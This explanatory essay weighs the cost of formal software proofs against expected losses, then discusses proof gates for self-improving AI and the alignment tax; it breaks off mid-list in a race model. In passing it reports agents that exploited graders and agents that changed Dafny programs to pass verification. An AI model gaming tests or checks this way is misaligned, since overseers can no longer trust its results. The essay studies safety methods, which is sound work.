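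A formal proof is more useful when people can't check the answer themselves. A referee can check a two-page olympiad solution by reading it, so a Lean version adds little. In July 2026, Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, listed a proof of 1.2 million lines about distances between points, and by November the longest proof had 17 million. Nobody can referee a proof that long by reading it, so an AI that could answer only in prose would have trouble convincing anyone.

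### Why software gets less out of this

A famous conjecture has a settled statement. Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis states for 167 years before anyone proved it. Programmers, by contrast, often write a specification for one product and revise it as they go. Such revisions are one reason Xu and colleagues count twice as many proof goals over seL4's history as in its current proof.

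Mathematics has a milder version of this problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI's theorem establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. Lean can't settle whether this is the theorem people wanted. But mathematicians could at least look up an official statement, and most software has nothing comparable.

The formal step is also easier when somebody has already written down why the answer is right. A mathematical paper gives an AI an argument to translate, even if it leaves gaps. Most working programs have only code and tests, so the prover has to find the invariants, which was most of the labour on seL4.

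Releasing a result before proving it is safe only if little can go wrong in the meantime. OpenAI's three faulty manuscripts were public for about a day and did little harm. A faulty program can leak data within minutes of release, and one written by a hostile AI could do its damage before the prover had finished. A verified-output system must therefore finish the proof before releasing anything. If the formal step took 17 hours, as it did for Navier–Stokes, users would wait 17 hours longer than for an unproved program, and could face a similar wait whenever an update changed something important.

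## When software makers and buyers choose to pay for proof

A company will accept that wait, and the rest of the verification tax, only if its bugs would otherwise cost it more. Let C be the added cost of a proof over the product's life. Let ΔL be the fall in expected loss, which is the sum of every loss the proof would prevent, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $50 million, for example, adds $500,000 to ΔL. Let s be the share of the loss that the maker bears, with customers and other people bearing the rest. The maker gains from paying for the proof when:

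C < s × ΔL

### A web shop, a cipher library and a kernel

The losses and shares in this table are made up. The shop has 50,000 lines of code, the cipher library has 10,000, and the kernel has 8,700, the same as seL4. The first price is $362 a line, taken from the seL4 accounts, and the second is a hundredth of that.

| Product | Loss prevented (ΔL) | Maker's share (s) | Maker's saving (s × ΔL) | Proof at $362 a line | Proof at $3.62 a line |
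|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | $500,000 | 30% | $150,000 | $18.1 million | $181,000 |
| Cipher library | $20 million | 2% | $400,000 | $3.6 million | $36,000 |
| Kernel | $10 million | 50% | $5 million | $3.1 million | $31,000 |

At the old price, only the kernel's maker pays for a proof. After the hundredfold cut, the library's maker does too, but the shop still doesn't, because it would spend $181,000 to save $150,000.

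The library was worth proving even at the old price, since a $3.6 million proof would have prevented $20 million of harm. But its maker gives it away and bears only 2 percent of the loss. At the new price, a proof for the shop would also prevent more harm than it costs, but most of the benefit would go to the shop's customers.

A hundredfold cut is realistic for some code. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* that AI proofs of Microsoft's cryptographic code cost "a few dollars per line" on average, excluding the cost of people reviewing the specifications. If specifications took the same labour as on seL4 and only the proof labour fell a hundredfold, the total would fall about nineteenfold. The library's proof would then cost about $190,000, which its maker would still pay, and the shop's would cost nearly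 $1 million.

### Bugs that other people pay for

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of the proofs that would have removed them. Bugs are also a negative externality, because users, not developers, bear the cost. A Dafny blog post cites an estimate that poor software quality cost the US economy $2.08 trillion in 2020. That is enough to justify many proofs, but no company decides whether to pay for them based on what bugs cost the whole economy.

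Dividing the rule by ΔL gives the smallest share at which a maker would pay:

s > C / ΔL

The hundredfold cut lowers the required share from 18 percent to 0.18 percent for the cipher library, and from an impossible 3,620 percent to 36 percent for the shop. Cheaper proofs can therefore make up for a small share, but a maker who loses nothing when the software fails still has no reason to pay for them unless they also save work or win customers.

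Kleppmann nevertheless forecast in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering "in the foreseeable future". He expected AI to write proofs without expert guidance within a few years, and the hard part would then be writing the specifications. He suspected that the main obstacle after that would be getting engineers to realise that proof had become practical.

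### Makers who paid before AI made it cheap

A fault in Intel's Pentium processor made it get some divisions wrong. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million to replace and write off the chips. Intel bore a large share of the loss because it could not repair the chips with a download and was replacing them at its own expense.

Intel has focused on proving arithmetic circuits correct ever since, according to company slides by Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). At first, proof mostly supplemented testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes how Intel made proof the main way of checking the part of the Core i7 that carries out instructions. Proof suits arithmetic well because two 64-bit numbers can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, far too many to test. Intel's method, symbolic simulation,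 runs the circuit on symbols that each stand for many inputs at once. The investment had a second benefit when engineers later used the same method to look for data leaks and found some that nobody had known about.

Cloud companies have a similar incentive because they run their own software and bear the consequences when it fails. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Amazon has used Lean to verify Cedar, which decides who may do what in an application. Amazon also uses the cryptographic library AWS-LC in many of its services. Ho and colleagues describe how researchers proved that the core assembly routines in the library's ML-KEM code compute the right answers. For the surrounding C code, the researchers proved only that it has no memory errors or integer overflows.

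Apple's engineers proved portable C versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA against formal versions of the standards, then proved that faster routines for ARM chips are equivalent to the C code they replace. One of their tools could not handle messages of arbitrary length in ML-DSA, so they tested that part thoroughly instead. Both companies accepted partial proof. A maker can apply the rule separately to each property of each component and stop when the next proof would cost more than it saves.

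Microsoft is paying for proof at the new prices as it gradually moves SymCrypt, the library that provides cryptography for Windows, from C to Rust. Ho and colleagues proved 16,700 lines of Rust, some of it experimental. At $3 to $5 a line, the AI's share of the work would cost about $50,000 to $84,000, compared with $6 million at the seL4 price. The proved Rust code was generally faster than the C code.

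The case for proof in aviation is less clear. David Dalrymple, the lead author on guaranteed safe AI, told Fortune (2025) that proof had historically been worthwhile only for very specialised uses, such as passenger aircraft autopilots and nuclear plant control. But Kleppmann observes that formal methods are uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft. Both can be right if makers prove a few critical parts and test the rest. A crash is extremely expensive, but if testing and backup systems already make one very unlikely, proof would reduce the expected loss only slightly.

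High-level security certification adds another reason to pay. A supplier that has to meet a standard before it can sell to a defence ministry gains the whole contract, as well as fewer bugs. If R is the extra profit from such sales, the rule becomes:

C < s × ΔL + R

R explains why some suppliers were willing to spend $1,000 a line on certification when most software makers would not have considered it.

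### Signal's proof and who paid for it

Signal has been the main public test of proof at the new prices. Its users choose it for its security, so a serious flaw would damage it more than it would damage most apps. Its engineers added SPQR, a layer of protection against future quantum computers, and set up proofs that rerun whenever a developer submits a change, according to iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer*. Those proofs covered only the core of the new code.

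In April 2026, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a public project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code in Lean. Signal is a partner. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, offered Cryspen's help and described the goal as covering the app too. In Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, the plan has three stages:

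| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Prove the protocols secure against a described attacker, and separately prove that individual functions in the code are correct |
| 2 | Connect the two, so that the security theorems apply to the code |
| 3 | Add the management of sessions and the way the protocols work together |

At the launch, people wrote the specifications and agents wrote proofs. The organisers were asking volunteers to help fill in both.

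Seven months later, Google DeepMind did much of the second stage's work in a separate project. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents had proved Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. The work took four weeks. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that the proof has 6.5 million lines of Lean and rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. About 5.3 million lines of the proof deal with the machine code, and the other 1.2 million with the protocol's security.

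The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they examined. The researchers put two old bugs back into a separate copy to check that the system could recognise a bad program. Both times the agents proved the copy was insecure, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that most of the team's effort went into specifications. The researchers concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Kleppmann correctly predicted that the difficulty would move to specification.

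The proof covers less than the headlines suggested. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it applies only to a small test program built from Signal's library for one-to-one messaging. It leaves out the rest of the library and the app, where attackers can look for weaknesses. Earlier in the year, *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal* (Truong, Terzo and Paterson, 2026) presented two practical attacks that used poorly documented features which formal analyses had missed. A maker who counts losses from such attacks in ΔL when the proof would not prevent them will pay too much for the proof.

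Signal paid nothing for DeepMind's work, and DeepMind has not disclosed what it cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. The project is therefore little evidence of whether a software maker would pay the full price. Foundations and AI companies can afford to prove a few famous programs correct for publicity or research, but not every program that would benefit. Chaudhuri, quoted in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, said there was "a long distance to go" before the team could do the same for all software.

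### Funding is ahead of use

Investors are betting that paying customers will appear. Axiom Math, whose prover solved the 2025 Putnam exam, had about 20 employees when it raised $200 million at a $1.6 billion valuation in March 2026. It plans to expand from mathematics into checking code. Matt Kraning of Menlo Ventures, one of the investors, told The Indian Express only that there were "early signs" that the technology could help.

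Its rival Harmonic made the same move in October. CNA reports that Harmonic's model Aristotle can now verify software in C and chip designs in Verilog. Harmonic had raised $120 million the previous November, at a valuation of $1.45 billion. The company's example came from DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, where Aristotle rebuilt part of the reactor's control software in four hours from one research paper and a 254-word prompt. That is impressive if the software works well, but one laboratory's experience does not show that there is a market.

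The Stanford computer scientist Clark Barrett co-founded a third startup, &Truth, and is its co-chief executive. Metz reports that &Truth and its rivals want to verify software in hours or days.

The figures for use are much weaker than those for funding. De Moura counted more than 8,000 public Lean projects and 200,000 installations of its editing tools in April. Mathematicians and students account for some of these, so the counts don't show how many companies sell proved software. The proved cryptography in products people already use is better evidence. Ho and colleagues list Firefox, Signal, OpenSSH, WireGuard and many Amazon services.

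A year on, Kleppmann's forecast looks right about cost, but proved software has not yet become mainstream. Ho and colleagues initially needed about six months to prove one layer of ML-KEM. They now need about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review to formalise, write and prove a whole additional algorithm. Slides from Lean describe another project, on a safety check in the Move programming language, that took 27 working days instead of an estimated five or six months. But most proved software is still cryptography, compilers and kernels, where people were already paying for proofs. Kleppmann gave no date for mainstream adoption, so his forecast could still come true.

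The evidence also supports Kleppmann's point about engineers' habits. Ho and colleagues found that product engineers distrusted code generated by verification tools because they feared they could not maintain it. Companies that adopted the proved library EverCrypt commonly kept their own unproved code for choosing between versions of an algorithm. The Microsoft team therefore proves the Rust code that its engineers write and keeps the proofs in separate files. This spares the product team the burden of maintaining generated code, which a price per line of proof doesn't include.

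### Testing first

More testing is often the strongest alternative to proof. A maker who already tests heavily has removed many of the bugs that a proof would find, which makes ΔL smaller. If better tests would prevent 90 percent of the cipher library's $20 million loss, proof could prevent only the remaining $2 million. The maker's 2 percent share of that is $40,000, which would barely justify buying a $36,000 proof and would not justify a $190,000 one.

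The bugs in Microsoft's project support this view. The proofs exposed an error in the SHA-3 code that could overwrite correct output when a program requested it in several pieces. The SymCrypt team independently found the same bug by comparing the results of different implementations. An outside audit independently found another of the bugs, a wrong limit in one of the code's own checks.

Another bug, in an implementation of FrodoKEM, was more dangerous. To reject messages that somebody has tampered with, the program compares two lists of 16-bit numbers. It collects every bit in which they differ into one number, d, which is 0 only if the lists are the same. It then computes:

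(d − 1), shifted right by 8 bits, keeping the last 8 bits

The answer should be 255 for equal lists and 0 for unequal ones. If d is 0, subtracting 1 wraps round to a 32-bit number made entirely of ones, so the result is 255. If d is 1, the result is 0. But if d is 65,535, the shift leaves 255, and the program treats two very different lists as equal. Shifting by 16 bits fixes the bug.

The original code gives a wrong answer whenever d is more than 256, which is 99.6 percent of its possible nonzero values. One test with random unequal lists would almost certainly have caught the bug. Tests that use only valid messages would always have missed it, because the two lists match in a valid message. Writing the proof meant dealing with the unequal case, but a careful tester would have thought of it too.

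Tests do worse when failures are rare or when an attacker is looking for them. The proof of seL4's C code found 144 bugs that earlier testing had missed. But Antithesis's tests found flaws in code the company had paid to verify. Proofs and tests miss different problems, and even Ho and colleagues test their specifications against official examples and check the compiled code for timing leaks, which their proofs don't cover.

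For most makers, it makes sense to test first and then prove the small parts where a rare failure would be very expensive. As proofs get cheaper, it makes sense to prove more parts. If testing prevented 80 percent of the loss, the kernel's maker would not buy the proof at the old price of $3.1 million, because it would save only the remaining $1 million. At the new price of $31,000, the proof would still be worth buying.

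### Proof as a way to work faster

So far, C has been positive. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, argues that proof now saves more work than it creates. When AI writes code faster than anyone can read it, human review becomes the bottleneck. If a checker can reject wrong work automatically, one person can direct many agents without reading everything they write. C would then be negative, and a maker would choose proof even if s were zero.

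Hickey, a formal-methods specialist, spent five weeks directing a small group of Claude agents on consumer subscriptions. They produced a compiler, a program that runs several tasks at once, a chip design and more than 320,000 lines of proved mathematics. Hickey reviewed none of the proofs and reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. In the mathematics project, the proof checker and the agents' reviews of one another caught design errors, which were recorded in a log with entries numbered up to 256.

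This shows that one expert can now do a great deal, but it doesn't show that proof made the work faster, because Hickey had no comparable run without proofs. The project measured a cost ratio for verification but withdrew it the same day, after another run changed the ratio by a factor of 52. One of the three runs fell within the traditional range, where verification makes the work 10 to 100 times as expensive.

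The proofs also covered only part of the chip. Of the 902 one-bit memory cells in the first design Hickey submitted, 288 came from designs that Lean had checked. Agents wrote the code for the other 614 without such a proof. The agents needed considerable attention, too. During a measured period of almost five days, Hickey was engaged for 37 hours and 21 minutes, or about 7.7 hours a day, including breaks of up to twenty minutes.

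The argument is still plausible when a specification is much shorter than the code or a standard already exists. Reviewing 500 lines of specification instead of 10,000 lines of code would save a lot of time. But seL4's specification is more than half as long as its code, and formal specifications are usually slower to read than code. For a web shop whose owner changes the requirements every week, reviewing the specifications could easily take longer than testing the shop.

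### What could change the sum

Cheaper attacks raise the expected loss. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help, at a median cost of $168. The conditions favoured the attacker, since no defenders were active, the safeguards were off and a setup error gave the model extra access. But an attack at that price is worthwhile even against a small business. If cheaper attacks doubled the web shop's preventable loss to $1 million, its 30 percent share would be $300,000, so it would gain by buying the $181,000 proof.

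Makers can use the same models to find and fix bugs, which weakens the case for paying for proof. CNA reports that researchers recently used AI to discover critical bugs in PHP, the language behind many websites, and that people around the world rushed to install the fixes. Testing will remain a strong competitor to proof if this kind of search becomes cheap and thorough enough, but proof will be more attractive if attackers usually find the bugs first.

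Liability law can affect whether software makers choose to pay for proof. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, so someone injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive also covers damage to property and the loss of personal data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally.

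This gives makers of medical devices and cars a stronger reason to prove their software. It gives the web shop less of a reason, because a leak of customers' private details or a purely financial loss does not by itself create a claim under the directive. Free software supplied outside any business is exempt, so the maker of a free cipher library may still bear almost none of the loss. But a company that builds the library into a commercial product can be liable for the library's defects, so it might pay for the proof.

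A maker can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries may limit this defence. Courts have not yet settled whether cheap proof weakens it, but a court might decide that a fault was discoverable if an AI could have found it in an afternoon by trying to prove the code correct.

Large buyers can increase R by refusing to buy software without a proof. Microsoft's behaviour suggests that such rules work. Its SymCrypt team plans to ship its Rust code in a form that preserves certification under FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptography, even though this prevents the compiler from fully optimising the code for each processor. If FIPS also required a machine-checked proof, suppliers would have to treat the proof as a cost of selling to the government.

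An insurer could do something similar by charging less to cover proved software. A discount of $40,000 a year would persuade even the web shop in the example, because it would cover the $181,000 cost of the proof in under five years. But the insurer would need to estimate how much proof reduces claims, and there are few proved products to base an estimate on. It would also have to check what the theorem covers, since most of the damaging bugs in Cryspen's libraries were outside the proved code.

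## Requiring a proof for every change a self-improving AI makes to itself

A software maker can decide once per product whether to require proof, but a self-improving AI would face that decision at every change. Any mistake it let through would be part of the version that makes the next change. Requiring an accepted proof for each change would stop such mistakes, but it would also delay every change, and the effect of those delays would compound.

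### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described the strictest version. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms about its hardware, its own initial code and its environment, and a utility function u, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof of this statement:

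u(run the rewrite now) > u(carry on as before)

The machine switches only when it has the proof. The rewrite may then replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

"Carry on as before" includes searching for better rewrites. If waiting for another rewrite would have higher utility, the inequality is false and the machine keeps waiting. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, that whenever the machine switches, switching has higher utility than waiting for an alternative, follows directly. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. A robot with the false axiom that its battery never runs out could prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

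The proof doesn't have to calculate either utility. A rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes a moment to install may be easy to prove worthwhile. But the machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber was not worried about improvements with no proof at all, because he thought humans could not do much about those either. Yet people improve software all the time without proving that the new version is better.

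### Tests instead of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool that seems certain to help a coding agent may just confuse the underlying language model, depending on how that model was trained.

Their system is a coding agent that edits its own Python code while the language model inside it stays fixed. It tries each new version on coding tasks and keeps every version that can still edit code. It then picks versions to modify further, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.

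After 80 changes, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with the original agent and 59.5 percent with the best one.

Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered its score at first. A rule that accepted only changes that raised the score would have blocked them. A Gödel machine could accept a temporary loss, because its utility includes later gains, but it would need a proof that those gains would outweigh the loss. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, approximates this by evaluating an agent partly on how well its descendants perform.

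Tests can have loopholes, though. *Infinity Machine* (2026) hid the grading from its self-improving research agent, but two of the graders were still exploitable for a full round before they were fixed. Even agents that write formal proofs usually change themselves without proving that the changes are improvements. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), Lean checks the agent's answers, but nobody proves that its new tools and methods are better. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026) also relies on benchmarks to decide which changes to keep.

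### Proving limits instead of improvement

Some newer systems restore part of the guarantee. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and a fixed error budget. If the budget is 5 percent, for instance, the first change might get 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent and so on. Provided the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve what they measure stays below 5 percent.

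*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses real proofs, but of a different statement. Dafny checks that an agent program obeys its specification for every input, whatever the weights of the model it calls. A language model writes the program in Dafny and attaches a contract to each place where the program calls a model. If the model's answer breaks the contract, the program tries again, and after enough failures it uses a fallback that has been proved to meet the contract. Further training can therefore change the weights without requiring a new proof.

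One of SEVerA's tasks was to add loop invariants and other annotations to Dafny programs so that the programs verify. Earlier agents had cheated by changing the programs, so SEVerA's contract requires the original code to stay the same. SEVerA verified 97.0 percent of the programs, compared with 86.9 percent for the best rival, and broke no constraints on any of the four kinds of task. The proof doesn't guarantee that a new agent is better than the old one, so SEVerA still measures that with tests.

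*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) is a system, written in Lean, for running agents. It proves limits on what agents may access and spend while letting them write new tools, but it doesn't prove that the tools work.

### Can tests keep the total risk bounded?

A gate that lets through one unsafe change in a thousand will let through about a thousand in a million. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore asks for two things at once. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and aₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe:

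δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite

The first condition bounds the total risk. The second ensures that the gate never effectively stops accepting safe changes.

Suppose the gate sees only some measurements of each change, and any measurements that a safe change can produce could also come from an unsafe one. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show that, under mild conditions on how much the two kinds overlap:

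aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, with C fixed and β between 0 and 1

So a gate that gets stricter about unsafe changes must also reject more safe ones. If δₙ = 0.01/n², the total risk is about 0.016. With β = ¾, aₙ is at most about 0.03C/n^1.5, so the sum of the aₙ is at most about 0.08C, however long the system runs. The sum also stays finite whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that the argument fails for some slower schedules, such as 1/(n(ln n)²).

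Scrivens also calculates a limit for a finite number of steps. Suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the values of δₙ may total at most 1 over a million steps, the gate can accept only about 87 of a million safe changes. Scrivens compares this with a verifier that is assumed to recognise half of the safe changes, and so accepts 500,000.

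The verifier starts from settings already proved safe with a margin m. If moving the settings by a distance d can shift the system's behaviour by at most L × d, every change smaller than m/L is safe, so the verifier only has to measure the distance.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that statistical gates are hopeless. The distance check is also a simple yes-or-no rule. The theorem doesn't apply to it because knowing L gives a distance within which no change is unsafe, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there.

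The figure of 87 also assumes a fixed amount of evidence about each change. If the overlap comes from noise in the tests, a developer can reduce it by running more tests. With 23 independent measurements, the centres of the bell curves would be √23, or about 4.8, standard deviations apart, and Scrivens's formula would give about 517,000 acceptances. In three physical systems, Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09. At those separations, matching the verifier would take roughly 2,700 to 6,500 measurements per change, which is a lot of testing but possible. More tests won't help if the danger never shows up in them, as with code that waits for a certain date before doing harm.

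The second condition also counts accepted changes regardless of how much they improve the system. A million changes within one small safe distance could leave an AI hardly better than it was. Going beyond that distance requires a proof that a new starting point is safe. Scrivens's calculations for four versions of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, allow only 2.3 to 11.6 steps before such a proof is needed.

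### Why a gate must miss some improvements

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, they prove that no program that always gives an answer can be both for every possible update.

Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and that the current program outputs 0. Someone proposes a replacement, q, with these instructions:

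- Run the gate on the proposal to switch to q.
- If the gate accepts, output 0.
- If the gate rejects, output 1.

The gate is wrong about q either way, because q is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. A classical theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Moser and colleagues extend the argument to gates that only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and to randomised gates that may be wrong up to a third of the time.

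The difficulty disappears if the gate considers only a fixed number of proposals and gives each one a fixed number of steps, because it can then run them all. The trick with q no longer works, because q can't finish running the gate within q's own time limit.

The gate is then reliable only for the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues give an example in which a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the program now solves only five tasks. Occasionally rerunning the tests with a longer time limit would expose the loss.

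A proof gate can be sound but not complete. Moser and colleagues, who checked their main theorems in Lean, show that it misses infinitely many improvements. Nobody knows whether those include many that developers would want. The result counts against proof gates less than it might seem to, because people don't find every improvement either, and missing some slows progress without making the gate unsafe.

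### Does safety rule out generality?

The most sweeping conclusion comes from Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Let P be the set of safe behaviours and Φ a rule that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita makes three assumptions about them:

- The successor's behaviour depends only on what the current program does, and not on how its code is written.
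- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor will have the same safety status. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which states that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Having a successor with the same safety status is such a property, because a program with no output has it and a safe program with an unsafe successor doesn't.

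Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety certificates are possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do, and that such systems are no longer general. This doesn't follow. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops, but it is easy to prove that a program stops if all it does is print "hello" once. Similarly, a particular AI may have a provably safe successor even if no method works for all AIs.

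The third assumption also excludes the systems a proof gate is meant to produce. Suppose a heater must never be set above 30 degrees. Fixed outer code runs an inner program for one second, sets the heater to 20 if it gets no answer, and lowers any answer above 30 to 30. An AI could rewrite the inner program forever, and one short proof would cover every version. SEVerA works in much the same way.

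Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem doesn't apply to a system restricted to certain kinds of change, but counts that restriction as a loss of generality. The conclusion therefore depends partly on how generality is defined, because an AI could be good at a very wide range of tasks while accepting only proved changes to itself. How much improvement it would give up is a practical question outside the theorem's scope.

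### Possible but too slow

Requiring a proof for every change can be possible in principle but useless in practice because the computation would take too long. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. A computer could in theory work out the best move in each, but at a billion billion positions a second it would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years.

Most proofs are nowhere near that hard, but even modest delays compound. Imagine two systems that each become 1 percent better with every change. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 changes in about two weeks, or one every 4.2 hours, so suppose both systems need 4.2 hours to find and test a change. One adopts it immediately, while the other stops to prove it first. With g for the gain per change, a for the basic time, v for the proof time and t for the total time, their abilities grow by these factors:

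without proof: (1 + g)^(t/a)

with proof: (1 + g)^(t/(a + v))

The table shows the results after 12 weeks. Three of the proof times come from the quickest, median and slowest updates that Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured for the xv6 proof, and the fourth equals the basic time.

| Proof time per change | Changes in 12 weeks | Final ability (start = 1) | Lead of the unproved system |
|---|---|---|---|
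| None | 480 | 119 | |
| 2 minutes | 476 | 114 | 1.04 times |
| 35 minutes | 421 | 66 | 1.8 times |
| 4.2 hours | 240 | 11 | 11 times |
| 12.2 hours | 123 | 3.4 | 35 times |

After 24 weeks, each lead in the table would be squared. The careful system would be behind by a factor of 3.2 with 35-minute proofs and by a factor of about 1,200 with 12.2-hour proofs, but by only 8 percent with two-minute proofs.

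These figures are only illustrative. Real gains don't stay at 1 percent forever, and if both systems run out of improvements, the slower one will catch up. The unproved system may also accept bad changes. If 6 percent of its changes made it 1 percent worse instead of better, it would improve no faster than a system that spent 35 minutes proving each change and accepted no bad ones.

Developers could also reduce the delay by working on the next change while the proof of the last one is still running, but they would have to discard that work if the proof failed. Under a strict gate, the unproved version could not help with the next change, so some of the benefit of each improvement would still arrive late.

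### Changes to the weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change the weights of its language model, and neither did the agent that Sengupta built at JPMorgan Chase (*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, 2026). *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) also excludes changes to weights. Code is divided into functions with separate purposes, and people can often specify what at least some of them should do. But a new set of weights is a long list of numbers, and nobody knows how to state in a formal language that these numbers make the model better at programming.

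People can state narrower properties, but proving them is hard even for small networks. Scrivens's distance check gives a full guarantee for changes to at most 17,408 parameters. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, about 7,000 times as many.

Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2 by adding 147,456 adjustable parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value on a fixed set of passages. All 50 changes tested within the permitted distance were safe. But the guarantee depends on an estimate of L, which Scrivens made from 100 random directions and multiplied by five as a precaution. The check was also very cautious, since 92 of 100 changes outside the permitted distance were safe too.

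This property doesn't need a proof, because anyone can run the changed model on the passages and calculate the perplexity. A proof would be more valuable for a property that covers all possible inputs, such as never helping to make a weapon, but such a property is much harder to specify. Scrivens also reports applying the method to a model with 7.6 billion parameters, but nobody has found a practical way to compute a proved value of L for models of that size.

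A proof gate that covered only the code around a model would miss much of what makes an AI more capable. In Sengupta's tests on 52 SWE-bench tasks, the choice of model mattered most. The self-modifying system's extra methods raised one model's score from 24 to 28 tasks and another's from 29 to 34. If a developer trained a better model, the gate could still check that the surrounding code kept it within certain limits, but it could not prove that the new weights were safe, or even better than the old ones.

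## Whether competing AI developers would accept the extra cost

A maker of ordinary software can weigh the cost of a proof against the cost of its own bugs. An AI developer also has to think about what its rivals will do while it waits for the proof, because delays compound when each AI helps to build the next.

### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers call this kind of cost an alignment tax, or safety tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned AI (one that does what people want it to do) rather than an unaligned one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

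markovial and Dakara, writing for the Alignment Forum, describe the two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, and people must choose between unaligned AI and none. Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with anything in between. Developers can pay the tax, perhaps by agreeing to pay it together, or researchers can reduce it. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano asks for algorithms that are secure, competitive and scalable, and thinks most research programmes are very unlikely to deliver them.

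The verification tax is the alignment tax of one method, proof. It is negative for some encryption routines, because the proved version runs faster, and at its maximum for advice about a job offer, because there is no theorem to prove. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives another example of a negative alignment tax. Models that write out their reasoning perform better and are also easier for people to oversee.

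### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what such a tax does when teams race to build the first powerful AI:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.
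- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

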